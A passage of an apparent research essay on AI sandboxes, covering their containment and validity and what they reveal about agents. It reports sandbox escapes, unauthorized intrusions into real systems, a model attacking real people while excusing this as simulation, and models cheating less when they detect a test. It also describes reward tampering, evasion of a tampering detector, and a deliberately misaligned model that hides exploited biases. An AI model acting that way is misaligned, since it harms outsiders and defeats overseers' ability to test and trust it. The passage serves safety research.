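Learning by trial and error usually takes the most experience. REALab's agents trained for about 100 million steps, which would take 28 hours at 1,000 steps per second and less than two minutes at a million. JaxLife gains speed by running the whole simulation on graphics processors. Lu and colleagues used a single processor to run 65,536 steps with 128 agents, or up to 8.4 million decisions. A language model that took two seconds per decision would need more than six years to make 100 million decisions in sequence. This is one reason language-model agents are usually trained before they enter a sandbox.

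### Telling an effect from an accident

Agents that do well in the worlds where they developed may do badly in others, so builders usually keep some worlds or opponents back for the final test. For example, Yang and colleagues compared their agents with agents from searches that had used ten software problems for guidance, and they left those ten problems out of the comparison.

A baseline, such as the 6% of episodes in which REALab's control agent disturbed the blocks, shows how often something happens by accident. A researcher needs about 350 episodes from each kind of agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 12% rate from a 6% rate at the usual 5% significance level. The episodes should come from several training runs, since a single run may happen to produce a clumsy agent.

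In an evolving world, even a long run may count as only one observation. In JaxLife, the agents' strips of fertile land eventually collapsed, and Lu and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions. They suggest switching off one feature at a time, such as communication, to see what changes. To learn much from this, a researcher would have to repeat the experiment many times with and without the feature.

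Logs help show how an agent got its result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) records each command an agent runs and each file it reads or writes. A program then applies fixed rules to the log and marks any cheating it detects. The benchmark reports cheating separately from correctness, because an agent can cheat and still produce a correct answer.

The log should include what the agent saw as well as what it did. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two AI judges, Codex and Claude, examined failed attempts. Without the screenshots, Codex changed its verdict in 12 cases and Claude in 13, and both found only about half as many of the grader's mistakes. Botworld can stop halfway through a step to show which robots have just inspected or destroyed others, before any program has responded.

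Exact resets let researchers rerun a world with only one thing changed. This is especially important in Core War, where a tiny change to a program can reverse the outcome of a battle. If the starting positions change too, nobody can tell which change was responsible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* generates each task from a fixed number, called a seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same files. Resetting the files doesn't make a language model behave the same way each time, though, because its output is normally partly random. Researchers therefore have to run the model many times from the same point, as in the tic-tac-toe experiment.

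The builder must choose the scaffold just as carefully. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, a model can seem competent with one scaffold and helpless with another because scaffolds differ in what they let it see and do. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same scaffold.

### Simple worlds and rich ones

Soares could work out what AIXItl would do in the Precommitment game without running it, because the game has two cells and five steps. But a world that small contains only the dilemmas its designer put there. A larger world may produce behavior that nobody planned, but the cause is much harder to find. For example, Lu and colleagues could measure how strongly JaxLife's agents reacted to messages, but they couldn't tell from this what the messages meant.

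The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals from 2026, asks for rich worlds. The foundation wants many agents based on the most capable models to interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and ways to communicate. It lists five requirements:

- The sandbox should support a realistic number of agents and a suitable variety of tools.
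- It should capture how the most capable agents really behave, without reducing them to rough abstractions.
- Researchers should be able to state the conditions under which its results apply outside.
- It should let them study dangerous group behavior without letting anything escape.
- Others should be able to reproduce the experiments and compare methods.

These requirements conflict, mostly because of cost. Suppose 100 agents each call a language model 1,000 times a day for 30 days, for a total of three million calls. Yang and colleagues paid about 0.07 cents per call when the small model GPT-5.6 Luna solved software problems, and about 2.3 cents when the larger GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote agents. At those prices, one run would cost about $2,000 with Luna and $70,000 with Sol, although part of the difference is due to Sol reading longer texts. Twenty runs, which is not excessive if results vary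 a lot, would cost about $40,000 with Luna or $1.4 million with Sol.

The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that smaller models trained to imitate the most capable ones could stand in for them. That might work, but someone would have to check that the imitations match the originals on the behavior being studied. Vaid's models reacted very differently to the same accepted cheat, so a model that is similar in other ways could easily produce misleading results.

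Making a world richer can also make its results harder to interpret. *REALab* proposes tasks that require agents to move the registers. This would solve the problem of agents that never discover tampering, and it would be more realistic, since a personal assistant can't avoid influencing the person who rates it. But a moved register would then no longer be a sign that anything was wrong.

Realism also does not guarantee that the interesting behavior will appear. After building more than 20 environments, Gerson and Aditya found that the models they tested rarely misbehaved consistently unless the setup was somewhat contrived. The main exception was cheating on realistic programming tasks, which they recommend studying next.

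One practical approach is to start with a rich world where agents have done something odd, then remove tools, agents and rules one at a time until the behavior stops. Botworld was designed with the end of this process, a pared-down world, in mind. The approach is less promising for behavior that needs a large population, such as the farming in JaxLife, which small populations never developed.

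## Can a sandbox hold a capable agent and still predict its behaviour outside?

A sandbox can fail because the agent affects things outside it, which is a safety problem, or because the agent behaves differently inside than it would outside, which is a validity problem. Small worlds such as Botworld and REALab are safe almost by default, but their agents have little in common with those that companies deploy. Language-model agents are much harder to contain, and they often recognize when they are being tested. In 2026, some acted against real people and systems during security tests. Findings about what an agent's design rewards carry over best from a sandbox to the outside, while figures for how often agents misbehave carry over badly.

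### What isolation has to stop

A Core War program can't run outside its simulator, and none of its instructions opens a file or a network connection. To get out, it would need a bug in the simulator that lets it run real machine code. The programs in Digital Red Queen exploited gaps in their simulator, but a number that grows too large spoils the experiment without letting the program escape.

An agent with a shell (a program that passes typed commands to the operating system) runs real commands, so the sandbox has to block the harmful ones and let the useful ones through. The model was also trained on a great deal of text about how such barriers work. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly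 and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models used the gaps in deliberately weakened sandboxes to reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how capable such agents have become. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had checked it for weaknesses and planted no way to break in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so it might do worse against a well-defended company. Even specialists made an error in building this test network, and a small research group will probably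 make more.

Setup errors can also let an agent out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

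In July 2026 an AISI test went wrong without any such error. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, as it normally did. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it did before resuming most of its work, including tighter control of internet access and monitoring of tests while they run.

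AISI (2026) also concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is especially important for embedded agents, since an agent that can edit its own instructions can delete the instruction not to leave the sandbox. Most of the experiments researchers have proposed for such agents don't need the internet. An agent can edit its notes, tamper with its tests or copy a teammate's cheat on a machine whose only outside connection is to the model.

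### Training the abilities under study

To study how agents manipulate each other or rewrite themselves, a researcher may have to train some that are good at it. The sandbox would then produce the abilities it was built to study, and isolation during the experiment wouldn't help if somebody used the results afterwards. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that useful abilities can carry over in this way. The scaffold that evolved with one Claude model also greatly improved another, and anyone can copy it because it is only code.

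One answer is to keep the agents small. In REALab, an agent learned to increase its reward by carrying blocks to a particular position, but it learned nothing about deceiving people and had no language to do it with.

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave in mostly harmless ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented study of 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor, could do harm. But a model like this is much less dangerous than a skilled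 manipulator, and it still lets researchers test methods for finding a hidden goal.

Narrow worlds give less protection when agents use ordinary language. An agent that learns to deceive its allies in Diplomacy does so in English, and the skill may be useful in other conversations. Trained habits can also spread, as when one Diplomacy model began to duplicate its diary entries.

A third option is to publish the findings and withhold the trained agents. This works best if the experiment is expensive to repeat. Yang and colleagues' search for better self-rewriting agents cost less than $7, so a description of the method would be nearly as useful as the agents.

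These replies seem adequate for nearly everything researchers have built so far. They are weakest for a project that trains a large language model to manipulate people or improve itself. Researchers planning such a project would need a good reason not to study existing models first, since some of them already cheat and copy cheats without any special training.

### Worlds whose inhabitants don't know of ours

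*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) proposed the simbox, short for simulation sandbox, which is meant to be both safe and informative. A simbox is a simulated society of AI agents who grow up, learn, cooperate and compete without ever finding out that our world exists. Researchers would use it to compare agent designs, scoring each on how well its agents do and on altruism, meaning how much the agents help others get what those others value or gain more control over their own futures.

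The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones could resemble Minecraft or a photorealistic film. In the largest, one agent would eventually win decisive power and then either save or destroy its world. This would test, as most experiments can't, whether an agent behaves well only while it is too weak to get away with anything else.

The worlds would have no computers, and the agents would have no words for "computation" or "simulation". Magic would replace technology as a difficult puzzle that agents have practical reasons to solve. Some spells would correspond to inventions such as nuclear weapons. Cannell compares the agents to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best become a Plato but would more likely become a farmer.

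This ignorance has two purposes. An agent that has never heard of computers can hardly plan to hack one, and it has no reason to perform for examiners if it doesn't suspect a test. Cannell expected more trouble with the second purpose, because many human societies have come to believe in an afterlife that depends on how people behaved. An agent with such a belief would have a selfish reason to be kind, and researchers couldn't easily tell its kindness from altruism. The designers would therefore have to write religions without divine judgment, or with judgment based on something irrelevant. Cannell mentions the Aztec afterlife, where a soul's destination could depend on how the person had died.

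Agents in a simbox, a simulated world sealed off for testing AI, are not automatically embedded. They have bodies in that world, but nothing there can interfere with their minds unless the world's magic can reach their memories. "Embedded Agency" describes a similar case in Alexei, who plays a video game that cannot alter his mind.

The agent that is tested also differs from the one that people use. Most agents would never leave the simbox, and for the riskier designs only a score would come out. Developers would then retrain the winning design on real data. Cannell estimates that simboxing might add about one training run to the many that a project needs anyway. But the deployed agent would have grown up in a completely different environment, and Cannell also argues that, among designs of similar power, the world a mind grows up in is the main thing that makes it different from others. If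 so, an agent's kindness in a simulated world of magicians is weaker evidence than we would like of how the same design will behave after training on the internet.

A more basic objection is that safety should not depend on an agent never discovering that it is in a simulation. Cannell's simulator would save computing power by working out details only where an agent is looking, and a careful experimenter inside might notice. Cannell replies that working out what lies beyond the simulation would take roughly as much computation as a whole civilization, which the operators would notice, and that agents at about the human level will come first. That may be right for early agents. Even so, the isolation should be strong enough to hold an agent that knows everything, so that an agent's ignorance matters only for the validity of the test.

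The opposite approach is to build an agent that always believes it is in a simulation under observation, so that it always behaves well. This also rests on a belief that evidence could overturn, and it could backfire if the agent concludes that nobody it harms is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied AISI's July incident by rebuilding the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its reasoning about simulation looks more like an excuse than a mistake.

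### Models that have read about tests

Cannell excluded agents that had learned from much of the internet, because they would be hard to contain and would spoil the test by recognizing it. This rules out nearly every current language model, since their training text explains what simulations are and how researchers test AI systems. A developer could try to filter out such text, but a model that has never read about computers can't write software, which is one of the main things people want language models for.

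Some models can identify the exact test they are taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for obscure information, worked out which benchmark the question came from and decrypted the answers.

A model that says it suspects a test is easy to detect. To look for awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of it. The first receives the activations h from one point in the model's processing and writes a short description of them. The second uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which penalises descriptions that leave out something important. The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers advise readers to trust recurring themes more than single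 claims.

In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It did not blackmail him, and it did not write in its reasoning that it suspected a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The researchers then sampled 50 points from each of many responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions treated the situation as a test. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, 2 of 50 conversations (4%) were counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

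The 5% line is a weak standard. With only 50 coding sessions, the true background rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The method also gives each response 50 chances to trigger a false alarm. If a description wrongly suggested a test once in 1,000 times, about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware.

Comparisons are more convincing, because the same errors should affect both sides. The researchers had a model rewrite test questions to sound like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to know which one it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several drops were small enough to be chance. The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measure moved in the expected direction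 on all six evaluations. Opus 4.6 therefore seems to represent tests as tests without saying so. How often it does this remains unclear, and the researchers recommend the measure only for comparisons.

### Does awareness change what a model does?

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic reported that the smaller Sonnet 5 spoke significantly more often than earlier models about being tested.

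For the November card for Mythos 5.2, a judge model looked for internal signs that the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test may become more careful, or it may take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

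In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the top of a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, describes it as very tentative, and chose the most telling change from earlier experiments. The model may also have taken the line as a hint about what the graders wanted, which isn't quite the same as believing it was being tested. Still, the size of the drop suggests that a low cheating rate in an obvious test is poor evidence of how a model will behave on work that doesn't look like a test. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most of peralice's tempting tasks, but it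 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading.

The same uncertainty applies to AISI's incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

A clean test result is weaker evidence that a model will behave well outside if the model may have recognized the test. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would cheat outside. Suppose also that such a model cheats in 80% of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of those it does, while an honest model never cheats. If no model recognizes the test, a clean result lowers the researcher's estimate from 20% to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. If a cheating model has a 75% chance of recognizing the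 test, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 0.16/0.96, or about 17%.

Bad behavior keeps more of its value as evidence than good behavior does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as an important sign of a problem even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This seems right, given how poor Mythos 5's justifications were, but researchers still need to check whether a confusing prompt or an impossible task explains the behavior.

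### What carries over from a small world

The agents in REALab and Core War have no concept of a test, so they can't suspect they are in one. In that respect they meet Cannell's condition better than any simbox with capable agents could. It is harder to say what researchers can learn about complicated agents from such simple ones.

An incentive that follows from an agent's design can carry over from a sandbox to the outside world, because it doesn't depend on what the world looks like. In REALab, the agent could raise its training signal by moving a block. Training on such a signal favors tampering, and would favor it equally if the signal were a number in a file. Applying this result elsewhere requires checking that training uses the signal, that the agent can change it, and that the agent is likely to discover how. A language-model agent with fixed weights isn't being trained while it works,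 so the argument applies to the training that produced the model, not to a single job.

A proof about an agent in a sandbox also applies outside it if the proof's assumptions hold there. The proof for decoupled approval covers feedback from people as well as from REALab's blocks, if its assumption about corruption holds. An agent that can persuade its supervisor to favour one particular action violates that assumption, even if decoupled approval works well in REALab.

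A failure in a small world can also refute a general claim. One REALab agent learned to evade the tampering detector, so penalizing detected tampering does not always prevent tampering. But this single case does not indicate how often a large model would do the same.

Of a sandbox's results, rates are the least likely to hold outside it. They depend on details of the setup, such as the distance to the blocks in REALab or the wording of Vaid's prompts. Even if the rate for each situation held exactly, the overall rate would still depend on how common each situation is. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% after seeing only honest work. If 1% of real jobs involved an accepted cheat and the rest only honest work, the overall rate would be 0.01 × 94% + 0.99 × 4%, or about 5%. If 30% did, it would be 31%. A sandbox can't measure that share, so someone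 has to count real jobs to find it.

Tests of ability have a similar limit. According to AISI, its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so success rates measured there don't apply to a company that has both. A success proves that the agent can do the task under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked a tool or enough time, or may have recognized the test and held back.

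Restrictions on access may carry over most reliably from the sandbox to real use. If an agent can't write to its grader because the grader runs on another machine, the same setup will protect the grader in real use, whatever the agent believes about its situation. This holds as long as the builder has set it up correctly and the agent can't break into that machine.
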